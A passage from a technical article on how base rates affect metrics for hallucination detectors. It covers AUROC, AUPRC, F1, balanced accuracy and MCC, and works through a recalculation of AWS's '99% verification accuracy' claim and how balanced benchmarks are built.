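where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.90 requires d = 1.81. To catch 80% of the hallucinated items, the threshold must be 0.84 standard deviations below their mean, at 0.97. About 17% of the faithful scores are above that point, so the FPR is 0.17. The table gives the results for this and three other AUROCs, with recall held at 0.80.

| AUROC | FPR | Precision at 50% | at 10% | at 2% |
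|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 0.007 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.69 |

At a 2% base rate, about ten of every eleven flags from a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 are wrong. Under the same assumptions, a precision of 0.5 would require an AUROC of about 0.98, and a precision of 0.9 would require 0.996. Differences between high AUROCs therefore matter more than they appear to. Raising the AUROC from 0.95 to 0.99 cuts the false positive rate by a factor of nearly ten.

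Equal spreads are a fair approximation for at least one real detector. The entity classifier of Obeso and colleagues has an AUROC of 0.90, from which the formula predicts a recall of 0.70 at an FPR of 0.10. Its actual recall there is 0.72. This match at one point does not show that the formula fits the rest of the curve, including the far left, which matters most when hallucinations are rare.

Suppose a second detector also has an AUROC of 0.90, but the standard deviation of its hallucinated scores is twice as large. This could happen if some hallucinations are crude inventions with extreme scores, while others are small slips that score much like faithful text. The variance of the difference between a hallucinated and a faithful score is then 1 + 4 = 5, so the mean of the hallucinated scores has to be 1.28 × √5 = 2.87. The table compares this detector with the one above at a base rate of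 2%.

| Recall | FPR, equal spreads | FPR, doubled spread | Precision, equal spreads | Precision, doubled spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.035 | 0.002 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 | 0.166 | 0.119 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 0.434 | 0.664 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

At a recall of 0.50, most flags from the detector with the doubled spread are right, while most from the detector with equal spreads are wrong. If the hallucinated scores instead had half the spread of the faithful ones, again with an AUROC of 0.90, precision at that recall would be only 0.12. The two curves in the table cross at a recall of about 0.85. Above that recall, the detector with equal spreads has the lower FPR, which offsets its higher FPR at lower recall and makes the two AUROCs equal.

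The harm from errors also depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose a missed hallucination is ten times as bad as a false flag, and 20 of 1,000 answers are hallucinated. Flagging nothing is then as bad as 200 false flags. With the best threshold for each detector, the errors are as bad as about 134 false flags for the one with equal spreads and about 88 for the one with the doubled spread, although their AUROCs give no reason to prefer either.

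### Pooling tasks with different base rates

AUROC is unaffected by the base rate only if the distributions of scores for right answers and for wrong answers stay the same. When a test set combines several tasks, differences between their base rates can raise AUROC even if the detector can't tell right answers from wrong ones within any task.

Suppose two tasks have 1,000 answers each. The first consists of requests for obscure citations, and 40% of the answers are hallucinated. The second consists of simple factual questions, and 5% of the answers are hallucinated. A detector gives every answer in the first task a score of 1 and every answer in the second a score of 0. Its AUROC within each task is 0.50 because all the scores there are tied. Pooling the tasks gives 450 hallucinated and 1,550 faithful answers, which form 697,500 pairs of one hallucinated and one faithful answer.

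| Hallucinated answer from | Faithful answer from | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | Factual questions | 380,000 | right order |
| Citations | Citations | 240,000 | tied |
| Factual questions | Factual questions | 47,500 | tied |
| Factual questions | Citations | 30,000 | wrong order |

If ties count as half, the pooled AUROC is (380,000 + 143,750) / 697,500, or 0.75. A detector with slight skill, such as an AUROC of 0.60 within each task, would have a pooled AUROC of 0.79 if it scored every citation higher than every factual question.

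Pooling tasks can also make a detector look worse than it is. If a detector has an AUROC of 0.90 within each task but gives every answer to a factual question a higher score than every citation, its pooled AUROC is 0.41. Perplexity and similar measures can easily differ between tasks because of things like the length or format of the answers, so pooling could either raise or lower the AUROC.

The pooled figure of 0.75 has some meaning. Someone monitoring both tasks with a single threshold would find more hallucinations by checking the citations first, because 40% of those answers are wrong, compared with 22.5% overall. But the score cannot help them choose which citations to check, and the task label would work just as well. The same problem can arise within one dataset if it mixes easy and hard questions, because a score that measures only question difficulty will separate the easy questions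 from the hard ones.

Li and colleagues avoid the problem by computing AUROC separately for each dataset and then averaging. However, their overall figures for one small Llama model give a programming dataset with 33 test answers the same weight as a trivia dataset with 1,964. Averaging also hides large differences between datasets. On text from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the detector SAPLMA has an AUROC of 0.81 on one programming dataset and 0.61 on another, but the summary table gives a single figure of 0.71 for code.

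### The precision-recall curve

The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall over the same thresholds as the ROC curve. A common way to compute its area, known as average precision, is to average the precision at each threshold that adds a hallucinated item. In the example with eight answers, these precisions are 1, 2/3 and 1/2, so the AUPRC is 0.72.

With ten copies of each faithful answer, the three precisions become 1, 1/6 and 1/11, and the AUPRC falls to 0.42. The scores and their order do not change, and neither does the AUROC.

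The AUPRC of a random score also depends on the base rate. At any threshold, a random score flags the same share of hallucinated items as of faithful ones, so recall equals FPR and the precision formula reduces to the base rate. Its precision-recall curve is a horizontal line at that height. Saito and Rehmsmeier point out that the chance level of AUPRC is therefore 0.5 in a balanced set but 0.09 when there are ten negatives for every positive. The chance level of AUROC is 0.5 in both sets.

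The next table gives the AUPRC of the two detectors from the normal-score examples, both with an AUROC of 0.90.

| Base rate (chance level) | AUPRC, equal spreads | AUPRC, doubled spread |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 2% | 0.30 | 0.63 |

AUPRCs from test sets with different base rates cannot be compared. With equal spreads, a detector with an AUROC of only 0.70 has an AUPRC of 0.69 on a balanced set, which is higher than the 0.60 of a much better detector on a set where 10% of the items are hallucinated. Correcting for the chance level does not make the values comparable. For the detector with equal spreads, the ratio of AUPRC to chance rises from 1.8 at a base rate of 50% to 15 at 2%, while the difference falls from 0.40 to 0.28.

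When both detectors are tested on the same set, AUPRC can show a difference that AUROC does not. At a 2% base rate, the detector with the doubled spread has about twice the AUPRC of the other. On a balanced set the difference nearly disappears, so AUPRC on a balanced benchmark shows little about how a detector would perform when hallucinations are rare.

Software can also miscalculate the area under the precision-recall curve by drawing straight lines between known points, which is correct for the ROC curve but not for this one, as Saito and Rehmsmeier explain. Among 1,000 answers at a 2% base rate, the detector in the running example catches 16 hallucinations with 98 false flags, and flagging every answer catches all 20 with 980 false flags. Midway between these points, a detector would catch 18 with 539 false flags, for a precision of 0.03, whereas a straight line between the two precisions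 would give 0.08. The error matters most when the points are far apart, as they are for detectors with only a few distinct scores. In 2015, Saito and Rehmsmeier found that a popular plotting package lacked the correct interpolation. *Precrec*, a paper about software for drawing both curves, also warns that tools for precision-recall curves tend to neglect important aspects of the calculation.

### The dispute over AUPRC for rare positives

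Saito and Rehmsmeier argue for precision-recall plots when positives are rare. In their example, a classifier has the same recall, FPR and accuracy on two small test sets, but its precision is 0.6 on the balanced set and 0.33 on the one that is a quarter positive. The ROC plot is the same for both sets. They argue that readers tend to misjudge what a given FPR means when negatives far outnumber positives. A precision-recall plot directly shows the share of flags that are correct.

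Their argument assumes that the test set resembles the data on which people will use the classifier. They say that the test data should ideally have the same class distribution as the original population, but acknowledge that this distribution is usually unknown. Many hallucination benchmarks are far from meeting this condition. A precision-recall curve from a test set with a 50% base rate overstates performance at a 2% base rate as much as the ROC curve does.

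McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the common claim that AUPRC is the better metric for comparing models whenever positives are rare. They show that both areas are averages over the scores of the positive items:

AUROC = 1 − average of F(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of F(t) / q(t)

Here t is the score of a positive item, F(t) is the FPR at threshold t, q(t) is the share of all items flagged at that threshold, and π is the base rate. π is fixed on a given test set, so the two metrics differ only in the division by q(t). Few items have very high scores, so q(t) is small at high thresholds, and AUPRC gives more weight to false flags there.

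In the example with eight answers, two neighbouring pairs are in the wrong order, with a faithful answer ranked immediately above a hallucinated one. Swapping the pair at 0.90 and 0.80 raises AUROC from 0.73 to 0.80, and so does swapping the pair at 0.60 and 0.40. AUPRC rises from 0.72 to 0.83 with the first swap but only to 0.76 with the second. McDermott and colleagues prove that correcting any such pair adds the same amount to AUROC, but adds more to AUPRC when the pair's scores are higher.

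Which behaviour is better depends on the use. An editor with time to check only the ten most suspicious references benefits from corrections to the ranking near the top. Someone who must find nearly every hallucination in a medical summary will set a low threshold, and benefits from corrections further down. McDermott and colleagues therefore recommend AUPRC when false positives are much more harmful than misses and fairness between groups is not a concern. They recommend AUROC when misses are especially harmful, and when researchers compare models without a specific use in mind.

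They say that these recommendations hold regardless of class imbalance. That is true once the relevant part of the score range is settled, but the base rate helps to settle it. Lowering a threshold is worthwhile only if the gain in recall, divided by the rise in FPR, is greater than

(1 − π) / π × cost of a false flag / cost of a miss

At a base rate of 50%, with misses and false flags equally bad, this ratio is 1. At 2%, it is 49, and a miss would have to be 49 times as bad as a false flag to bring it back to 1. If misses are ten times as bad, as in the earlier example, the best thresholds have FPRs of about 4% for the detector with equal spreads and 1.5% for the one with the doubled spread. Rarity therefore often makes the high scores more important, which is a reason to look closely at that part of the curve, but it doesn't follow that AUPRC's particular weights are the right ones.

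McDermott and colleagues also argue that AUPRC can favour groups with more positives. Their theorem covers a model whose scores are accurate probabilities for one group. As the base rate in that group approaches zero, the correction that raises AUPRC the most is almost certain to involve only items from the other group. In simulations with two groups, whose base rates were 5% and 1%, they repeatedly chose among small random changes to a model's ranking. Choosing by AUPRC improved the ranking for the group with the higher base rate and worsened it for the other, while choosing by AUROC improved it for both.

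The evidence from real data is weaker. McDermott and colleagues trained models on four datasets often used in fairness research and compared groups defined by sex and race. The results were mixed where the groups had similar base rates, and the predicted bias was mild where the base rates differed more. The bias grew with the difference in base rates (a rank correlation of 0.905). None of the datasets concerns hallucinations, and the theorem assumes accurate probabilities, which language models often do not produce.

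Still, the mechanism could affect a developer who selects a hallucination detector by its AUPRC on mixed tasks. In the example with citations and factual questions, most of the top scores would probably belong to citations, so AUPRC would mainly rise when the detector ranked citations better. A detector's AUPRC could improve even as it got worse at the factual questions. Pooled AUROC is also biased, because a detector can raise it by telling the tasks apart. Computing either metric separately for each task avoids both problems.

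The preference for AUPRC is widespread but often poorly supported. McDermott and colleagues used language models to help search more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claim AUPRC is superior for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cite no source, and another 135 cite only works that do not make the claim. The most cited source argues that the precision-recall curve can be more informative, but this does not establish the same for the area, which combines the curve's many operating points into one number. Much of Saito and Rehmsmeier's argument is also about the plots, although they consider AUPRC effective for comparing classifiers.

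### Partial AUROC and a reference base rate

If only low FPRs are acceptable, one remedy is to report partial AUROC, the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen FPR limit. Dividing this area by the limit gives the average recall over that range. With a limit of 2%, the average recall is about 0.28 for the detector with equal spreads and 0.59 for the one with the doubled spread, although their full AUROCs are identical. A random score would have an average recall of 0.01.

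Saito and Rehmsmeier describe related measures from fields where people examine only the highest-scoring items. ROC50 adds up the true positives found until there are 50 false positives. The concentrated ROC plot stretches the left side of the FPR axis. At one of their settings, FPRs from 0 to 0.5 take up 97% of the width, but the area under the curve still reflects the whole range.

Partial AUROC still averages over many operating points, and it gives neither a threshold nor a precision. Its value depends on the limit on the false positive rate (FPR), so results with limits of 2% and 10% are not comparable, and the ranking of two detectors can change if their curves cross between those limits. Authors also need to say whether they divided the area by the limit. The estimate depends on few faithful answers, because an FPR limit of 2% leaves only the ten that score highest in a test set with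 500.

The other remedy is to calculate precision at a stated reference base rate, regardless of the share of hallucinated items in the test set. The precision formula converts the recall and FPR at each point on the ROC curve into precision at that rate. Kim and colleagues did this for single operating points on HALLMARK. Doing it for every point produces a precision-recall curve at the reference rate. If all papers used the same rate, say 2%, their AUPRCs could be compared without being affected by differences in test-set balance, though differences in the test material would still matter.

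The conversion gives each faithful item a larger weight, which also magnifies chance errors. At a reference rate of 2%, each faithful answer in the set of eight counts as 29.4. The AUPRC is then 0.37, nearly all from the hallucinated answer at the top of the list. If the top two answers changed places, the AUPRC would fall to 0.04, but the AUROC would fall only from 0.73 to 0.67. Larger test sets reduce this instability, but the precision of the highest-scoring flags always depends on how many faithful items happen to score that high.

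Recalculation also assumes that recall and FPR will stay the same in real use, and it requires the underlying operating points. A reader who has only an AUROC or an AUPRC cannot convert it to another base rate without assuming a shape for the score distributions. With an AUROC of 0.90, changing only the assumed shape moved precision from 0.12 to 0.83. Authors can make this assumption unnecessary by publishing the ROC curve as a table of recall and FPR values, with enough points and decimal places at low FPRs.

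## Accuracy, F1 and precision at fixed recall

Papers and product pages often report a single accuracy or F1 score, measured at one threshold. Both metrics depend on the base rate. As hallucinations become rarer, the accuracy of the detector in the running example rises and its F1 falls, even though its recall is 0.80 and its FPR is 0.10 in every column below.

| | Base rate 50% | 10% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
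| Accuracy, running detector | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy, never flagging | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| F1, running detector | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| F1, flagging everything | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

### Accuracy and never flagging

Accuracy is the share of all items that a detector classifies correctly, either by flagging a hallucinated item or by passing a faithful one. With π for the base rate, R for recall and F for the FPR,

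accuracy = πR + (1 − π)(1 − F)

At a base rate of 2%, the second term has 98% of the weight, so recall hardly affects accuracy. If the running detector missed every hallucination and kept its FPR, its accuracy would fall only from 0.898 to 0.882.

A detector that never flags anything has an accuracy of 1 − π. Subtracting this from the accuracy formula leaves πR − (1 − π)F, the share of answers flagged correctly minus the share flagged wrongly. A detector is therefore more accurate than one that never flags only if more than half of its flags are right. At a 2% base rate, the detector in the running example raises 16 true flags and 98 false ones per 1,000 answers. It classifies 898 answers correctly, while a detector that never flags classifies 980 correctly but finds no hallucinations. So if a paper reports an accuracy below the share of faithful items in its test set, the detector's precision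 must be below 0.5.

Never flagging anything looks good here because accuracy treats a miss and a false flag as equally bad. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false flag, the errors made by the detector in the running example are as bad as 138 false flags, and the errors from never flagging are as bad as 200.

### F1 and flagging everything

A detector that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate, so its F1 is

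2 × π × 1 / (π + 1) = 2π / (1 + π)

A detector that flags every item has an F1 of 2π / (1 + π), where π is the base rate. This is 0.67 at a base rate of 50%, 0.82 at 70% and 0.04 at 2%. It is also the best F1 that a detector with no information can expect. A detector that flags a random share s of the items has a recall of s and a precision of about π, so its F1 is about 2πs / (π + s), which rises with s. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that flagging every item is optimal for such a detector at any base rate above zero.

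Some real systems come close to this baseline. Kim and colleagues tested small open-weight models as reference checkers, and several flagged more than 95% of the entries. Such a checker has an F1 of about 0.7 on their benchmark, but its flags carry almost no information.

F1 scores from different test sets are hard to compare unless readers know the baseline for each, which is the F1 from flagging every answer. *FlashAttention with Statistics* reports a best F1 of 0.79 on a filtered version of HaluBench, a collection of question-answering sets, and 0.64 on the question-answering part of RAGTruth. In HaluBench, 409 of the 904 test answers are hallucinated, so the baseline is 0.62. RAGTruth has 160 hallucinated answers among at most 900 (six generators and 150 questions), or about 18%, so its baseline is about 0.30. The improvement over the baseline is therefore larger on RAGTruth, despite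 the lower F1. A detector that only counts words also has a lower F1 on RAGTruth (0.41 against 0.63 on HaluBench), although its AUROC is higher there (0.70 against 0.58).

### The positive class and averaged F1

F1 leaves out correct passes when hallucinations are the positive class, so its value changes if faithful answers are the positive class instead. The formula then counts correct passes and leaves out true flags. At a 2% base rate, the detector in the running example passes 882 faithful answers, wrongly flags 98 and misses 4 hallucinations, so its F1 is 2 × 882 / (2 × 882 + 98 + 4) = 0.95 for the faithful class, compared with 0.24 for the hallucinated class.

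| F1 of the running detector | Base rate 50% | 10% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated class positive | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| Faithful class positive | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Macro average of the two | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Micro average of the two | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1s for the two classes, so it doesn't matter which class is called positive. It still depends on the base rate, as *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a paper on metrics for language models that act as judges, points out. Its chance level is at most one divided by the number of classes, or 0.5 for two, according to *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024). A detector that never flags anything scores 0.49 at a 2% base rate, so the 0.59 scored by the detector in the running example is only slightly better.

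Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that researchers compute macro F1 in two ways. Some average the F1 scores of the classes, while others first average precision and recall over the classes and then take the harmonic mean of those two averages. For the detector in the running example at 2%, the second method gives 0.68 instead of 0.59. Opitz and Burst show that the two results can differ by as much as 0.5 and can rank classifiers differently.

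Micro F1 pools the counts from all classes before applying the formula. When every item belongs to exactly one class, each error is a false positive for one class and a false negative for another, so micro F1 equals accuracy. In an example from *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a classifier labels 80 of 100 items correctly across three classes, so its micro F1 is 80%, although it finds only half of the items in one class. *Balanced Accuracy*, however, uses "micro average F1" to mean the ordinary F1 of the positive class. At a 2% base rate, the running detector's "micro F1" could therefore be 0.90 under the first definition or 0.24 under the second.

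Authors also average F1 over tasks. In the earlier example of two equally large tasks, 40% of the answers to citation requests and 5% of the answers to simple factual questions were hallucinated. With the same recall and FPR on both tasks, our example detector has an F1 of 0.82 on the citation requests and 0.43 on the factual questions. The average is 0.63, but pooling the counts from both tasks gives an F1 of 0.75, because most of the hallucinations are in the answers to citation requests.

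### Balanced accuracy and the Matthews correlation coefficient

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of faithful items that the detector passes:

balanced accuracy = (R + 1 − F) / 2

The running detector has a balanced accuracy of 0.85 at every base rate. Never flagging, flagging everything and flagging at random all score 0.50. *Balanced Accuracy* recommends the metric for choosing a judge model whose verdicts will be used to estimate how common something is. The formula for estimating a base rate from a flag rate divides by R − F, also called Youden's J, which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. A larger R − F makes the estimate less sensitive to errors in the flag rate.

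When hallucinations are rare, balanced accuracy gives too little weight to the FPR for someone who checks flags. A detector with a recall of 0.71 and an FPR of 0.01 has a balanced accuracy of 0.85, the same as the detector in the running example. But at a 2% base rate its precision is 0.59, while the example detector's is 0.14.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between flags and labels when both are written as 0 or 1. If q is the share of all items that the detector flags,

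MCC = (R − F) × √(π(1 − π) / (q(1 − q)))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a perfect detector and averages 0 for random flags. It is undefined for a detector that flags everything or nothing, though software usually returns 0. Kim and colleagues found that MCC changed by no more than 0.03 between two splits of their benchmark, which have base rates of 54.2% and 62.5%, but it changes much more at low base rates. For the detector in the running example, it falls from 0.70 at a base rate of 50% to 0.56 at 10% and 0.31 at 2%.

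On a single test set, MCC can reveal when a checker gets a high F1 by flagging most items. DeepSeek-V3.2, which flagged 70% of the valid references, has a higher F1 than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the benchmark but a lower MCC (0.27 against 0.47).

### Choosing the threshold

Researchers who choose the threshold with the best F1 on the test set report an inflated F1, because the choice exploits chance patterns in that set. The best F1 over all thresholds is at least 2π / (1 + π), the F1 from flagging every answer, and it is usually higher even when the detector's score is useless. In the earlier example, where three of the eight answers were hallucinated, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.55 and the detector's best threshold gives 0.67. If the hallucinated answers were ranked at random, the best F1 would still average 0.65. This inflation shrinks as the test set grows.

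Choosing the threshold on separate validation data removes this advantage, but the validation set usually comes from the same source as the test set and has a similar base rate. *FlashAttention with Statistics* chooses a new threshold for every combination of benchmark, model and set of features. Someone who monitors a mixture of tasks with one threshold, or who has no labelled examples, should therefore expect lower F1s than the paper reports.

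The threshold that maximises F1 depends on the base rate. Lipton and colleagues show that if the scores are accurate probabilities, the best threshold is half the highest achievable F1, so it never exceeds 0.5 and varies with the other answers in the set. A detector using this threshold might flag an answer with a 10% probability of being hallucinated when the other answers are safer, but pass it when they are riskier.

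A threshold chosen on balanced data can work badly when hallucinations are rare. The table shows this for the detector with normally distributed scores, equal spreads and an AUROC of 0.90, using two thresholds on 1,000 answers, of which 20 are hallucinated.

| Base rate at which the threshold maximises F1 | Recall | FPR | True flags | False flags | F1 at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.87 | 0.24 | 17 | 235 | 0.13 |
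| 2% | 0.35 | 0.014 | 7 | 14 | 0.34 |

On balanced data, the highest F1 is 0.82, so the threshold that maximizes F1 flags any answer with a hallucination probability of at least 41%. When the base rate is 2%, an answer with the same score as one at that threshold has a hallucination probability of 1.4%. With the same threshold, the detector would therefore flag some answers that are less likely than average to be hallucinated.

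A threshold re-tuned to maximise F1 at the right base rate may still be unsuitable. The theorem of Lipton and colleagues implies that maximising F1 amounts to treating a miss as (2 − F1) / F1 times as bad as a false flag, where F1 is the highest value the detector can reach. For the detector in the table, this ratio is 1.4 on balanced data and 4.8 at a 2% base rate. The ratio depends on how well the detector works and how common hallucinations are, not on how much harm each error causes. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false flag, the best FPR at a 2% base rate is about 4%, which lies between the two thresholds in the table. A developer who can estimate the harm should use that estimate to set the threshold instead of maximising F1.

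### Fixing recall, FPR or precision

Another approach is to fix one quantity at a level that the user needs and report another.

| Metric | What it tells a user | Depends on the base rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Recall at fixed FPR | How many hallucinations the detector catches if it may flag, for instance, 1% of faithful items | No |
| FPR at fixed recall | How many faithful items it flags if it must catch, for instance, 95% of hallucinations | No |
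| Precision at fixed recall | How many of its flags are right if it must catch, for instance, 80% of hallucinations | Yes |
| Recall at fixed precision | How many hallucinations it catches if, for instance, half of its flags must be right | Yes |

Like precision at fixed recall, recall at fixed precision falls sharply when hallucinations are rare. In a balanced set, the detector with normal scores, equal spreads and an AUROC of 0.90 can catch every hallucination with a precision of 0.5 by flagging everything. At a 2% base rate, it can catch only about 20% of hallucinations at the same precision.

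The table shows more of Obeso and colleagues' results for text from Llama-3.3-70B. LongFact contains prompts for long factual answers, TriviaQA contains questions with short factual answers, and MATH contains mathematical problems to solve. The linear probe is a simple classifier on the model's activations, and the LoRA probe combines such a classifier with small trained additions to the model's weights. The last column is calculated from the recall.

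| Test set and detector | AUROC | Recall at 10% FPR | Precision at a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, entropy | 0.712 | 0.303 | 6% |
| LongFact, semantic entropy | 0.714 | 0.392 | 7% |
| LongFact, linear probe | 0.867 | 0.645 | 12% |
| LongFact, LoRA probe | 0.905 | 0.723 | 13% |
| TriviaQA, LoRA probe | 0.983 | 0.949 | 16% |
| MATH, linear probe | 0.864 | 0.688 | 12% |
| MATH, LoRA probe | 0.875 | 0.648 | 12% |

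Entropy and semantic entropy have almost the same AUROC on LongFact, but semantic entropy catches about 30% more hallucinations at this FPR. On MATH, the LoRA probe has a higher AUROC than the linear probe but lower recall. Recall at a fixed FPR therefore provides information that AUROC does not.

An FPR of 10% is too high when hallucinations are rare, since even the near-perfect recall on TriviaQA would give a precision of only 16%. Recall at an FPR of about 1% would be more useful, and a paper can report it from the same scores.

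The right limit also depends on what happens to flagged text. Obeso and colleagues had a system stop and answer "I don't know" whenever a token's score passed a threshold, so each false flag replaced a correct answer with "I don't know". Without this check, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the short factual questions in their tests and got fewer than 30% of those right. At a threshold that reduced hallucinations meaningfully, the system lost about half of its correct answers, so recall measured at a 10% FPR does not describe its performance there.

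When hallucinations are rare, a threshold is easier to set for a fixed FPR than for a fixed recall, because the developer needs only faithful examples, which are plentiful. Setting it for a given recall requires hallucinated examples, and people may have to check many answers to find enough of them. In both cases, developers should choose the threshold on validation data, since choosing it on the test set uses the test labels.

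### Amazon's claim of 99% verification accuracy

"Accuracy" in a product claim can refer to a different quantity. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells Automated Reasoning checks, which compare a chatbot's answers with a company's written policies. Language models translate the policies into logical rules and each answer into logical claims. A program called a solver then tests whether the claims follow from the rules.

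The launch post was AWS News Blog's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025). On the same day, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) reported up to 99% accuracy "at detecting correct responses", without naming a test set or a formula. AWS still used the figure in June 2026, in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026).

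The closest match in the company's research is a metric called soundness. Three months after the launch, Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, reported a soundness above 99%. That this is the quantity behind the product claim is an inference from the matching number and product. Another version of the paper, by An, Bayless and colleagues, gives the definition and the full counts:

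soundness = 1 − (wrong answers approved / all answers)

They tested the system on 563 question-answer pairs about policy documents, of which 377 were correct. They made most of the others by mechanically altering correct answers, for instance by removing a necessary condition or negating the claim. They ran each pair three times. The strictest setting gave the following results.

| | Approved | Not approved | Total |
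|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 169 | 962 | 1,131 |
| Other answers | 10 | 548 | 558 |

Soundness is 1 − 10 / 1,689, or 99.4%. Accuracy in the usual sense is (169 + 548) / 1,689, or 42.4%. The system approved only 14.9% of the correct answers. An and colleagues report this figure as recall because they treat correct answers as the positive class. It is also the detection rate if "detecting correct responses" is taken literally.

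Of the 179 approved answers, 169 (94.4%) were correct, which is the figure that matters to someone reading an approved answer. That share would rise to about 99.4% if only 5% of all answers were wrong and the detector's error rates stayed the same.

With hallucinated answers as the positive class instead, the system has a recall of 98.2% and an FPR of 85.1%. A refusal to approve an answer multiplies the odds of an error by only 1.15, while an approval reduces them about eightfold. F1 also depends on the choice of positive class. It is 0.26 for correct answers and 0.53 for hallucinated ones, where rejecting every answer would score 0.50.

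Two trivial baselines for soundness are a system that approves nothing, which scores 100%, and one that approves everything, which scores 1 − π. Approving everything scores 67% on this test set but 98% at a 2% base rate. If fewer than 1% of answers were wrong, it would meet the company's target of 99%.

An and colleagues acknowledge that a system can raise its soundness by abstaining, so they also report recall. They chose soundness over precision because companies that run chatbots want to know how often a request leads to a wrong approval. They also argue that withholding approval is not a failure, because the chatbot can revise its answer or pass the question to a person. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. The design is reasonable where a wrong approval does serious harm, but the headline figure leaves out most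 of the burden on users.

In the same test, SelfCheckGPT, which looks for inconsistencies between repeated answers, approved 86.3% of the correct answers and had an accuracy of 83.8%, about twice that of the AWS system. But it also approved 118 wrong answers, compared with 10 for the AWS system, so its soundness was 93.0%.

The main test used automatically translated policy rules that no one had corrected. In a small case study on an airline's refund policy, several hours of human corrections raised the share of correct answers that the system approved from 25% to 45.5% (20 of 44). With the corrected rules, the system approved none of the 18 wrong answers, for a soundness of 100%. The people correcting the rules had access to about two thirds of the test cases, so the improvement may be smaller on new questions.

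## Balanced and constructed test sets

In many test sets for hallucination detectors, about half of the items are hallucinated, far more than in most real use. If researchers reached that share by discarding faithful answers at random, the precision formula can correct for the difference. But often they had a language model write false answers deliberately, or chose questions that models tend to get wrong. Recall and FPR may then differ between the test set and real use, and if they do, the formula gives the wrong precision.

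### How a test set becomes half hallucinated

One way to build a balanced test set is to take questions with known correct answers and have a language model write a wrong answer to each. When the set includes both answers to every question, exactly half of its answers are hallucinated. Nobody has to label them, because researchers already know which ones were written to be wrong.

Another method, subsampling, starts with answers that models gave to ordinary prompts. Suppose people have labelled 10,000 such answers and found that 200 were hallucinated. Keeping those 200 and drawing 200 of the 9,800 faithful answers at random gives a balanced set. The drawback is that someone has to label the 10,000 answers first.

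Researchers can also raise the share of hallucinations before labelling, by choosing questions on which a model's repeated answers disagree or its answer looks unlike the reference answer. HaluEval 2.0, a set of 8,770 questions, uses this kind of selection, and the benchmark paper *HalluLens* (2025) warns that this may overstate how common hallucinations are in real use.

### A changed mix and changed items

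Random subsampling changes only the mix of hallucinated and faithful answers. In the example above, each remaining faithful answer represents 49 of the original ones. The example detector, with a recall of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10, flags about 160 of the hallucinated answers and 20 of the faithful ones. Multiplying the 20 false flags by 49 gives 980, so precision on the original 10,000 answers is 160 / 1,140, or 0.14, which matches the result from the precision formula.

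Such a correction is not possible if the test set contains different kinds of answers from those in real use. Suppose the faithful answers in the test set are short and close to the wording of their source, while those in real use are longer and paraphrase more. The detector might then wrongly flag 20% of faithful answers in real use, compared with 10% in the test set. The table shows the effect on 1,000 answers.

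| | Recall | FPR | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced test set | 0.80 | 0.10 | 400 | 50 | 0.89 |
| Same kinds of answers, 2% base rate | 0.80 | 0.10 | 16 | 98 | 0.14 |
| Harder faithful answers, 2% base rate | 0.80 | 0.20 | 16 | 196 | 0.08 |
| Harder answers of both kinds, 2% base rate | 0.60 | 0.20 | 12 | 196 | 0.06 |

Someone with only the balanced test set can calculate the second row but not the third or fourth. Changes of this size do occur. For example, GPT-5.1's FPR on HALLMARK nearly doubled for references to newer papers.

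The error can also go the other way. If researchers chose difficult questions, the faithful answers in real use may be easier than those in the test set, and the FPR lower. With an FPR of 0.05 and unchanged recall, precision at a 2% base rate would be 0.25 instead of 0.14.

If a test set contains every kind of answer found in real use but in the wrong proportions, reweighting the results to match real use can partly correct the error rates. For example, if the detector's FPR is 0.10 on short faithful answers and 0.30 on long ones, and users receive equal numbers of both, the FPR in use is 0.20. Reweighting requires enough labelled answers of each kind to measure the separate rates. If the test set has no long answers, reweighting cannot show how the detector handles long ones.

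### HaluEval, HaluBench and RAGTruth

Three of the most common test sets differ greatly in how they were made.

| Test set | Source of hallucinated answers | Source of faithful answers | Unit of the label | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, question answering | ChatGPT, told to write a wrong answer | Reference answers | Answer | 50% |
| HaluEval, general queries | ChatGPT, answering normally | ChatGPT, answering normally | Answer, with passages marked | 19.5% |
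| HaluBench | Mostly ChatGPT and GPT-4o, told to write wrong answers | Mostly reference answers | Answer | About 48% |
| RAGTruth, all tasks | Six models, answering normally | The same six models | Answer, with passages marked | 43.1% |
| RAGTruth, question answering | The same six models | The same six models | Answer, with passages marked | 29.1% |

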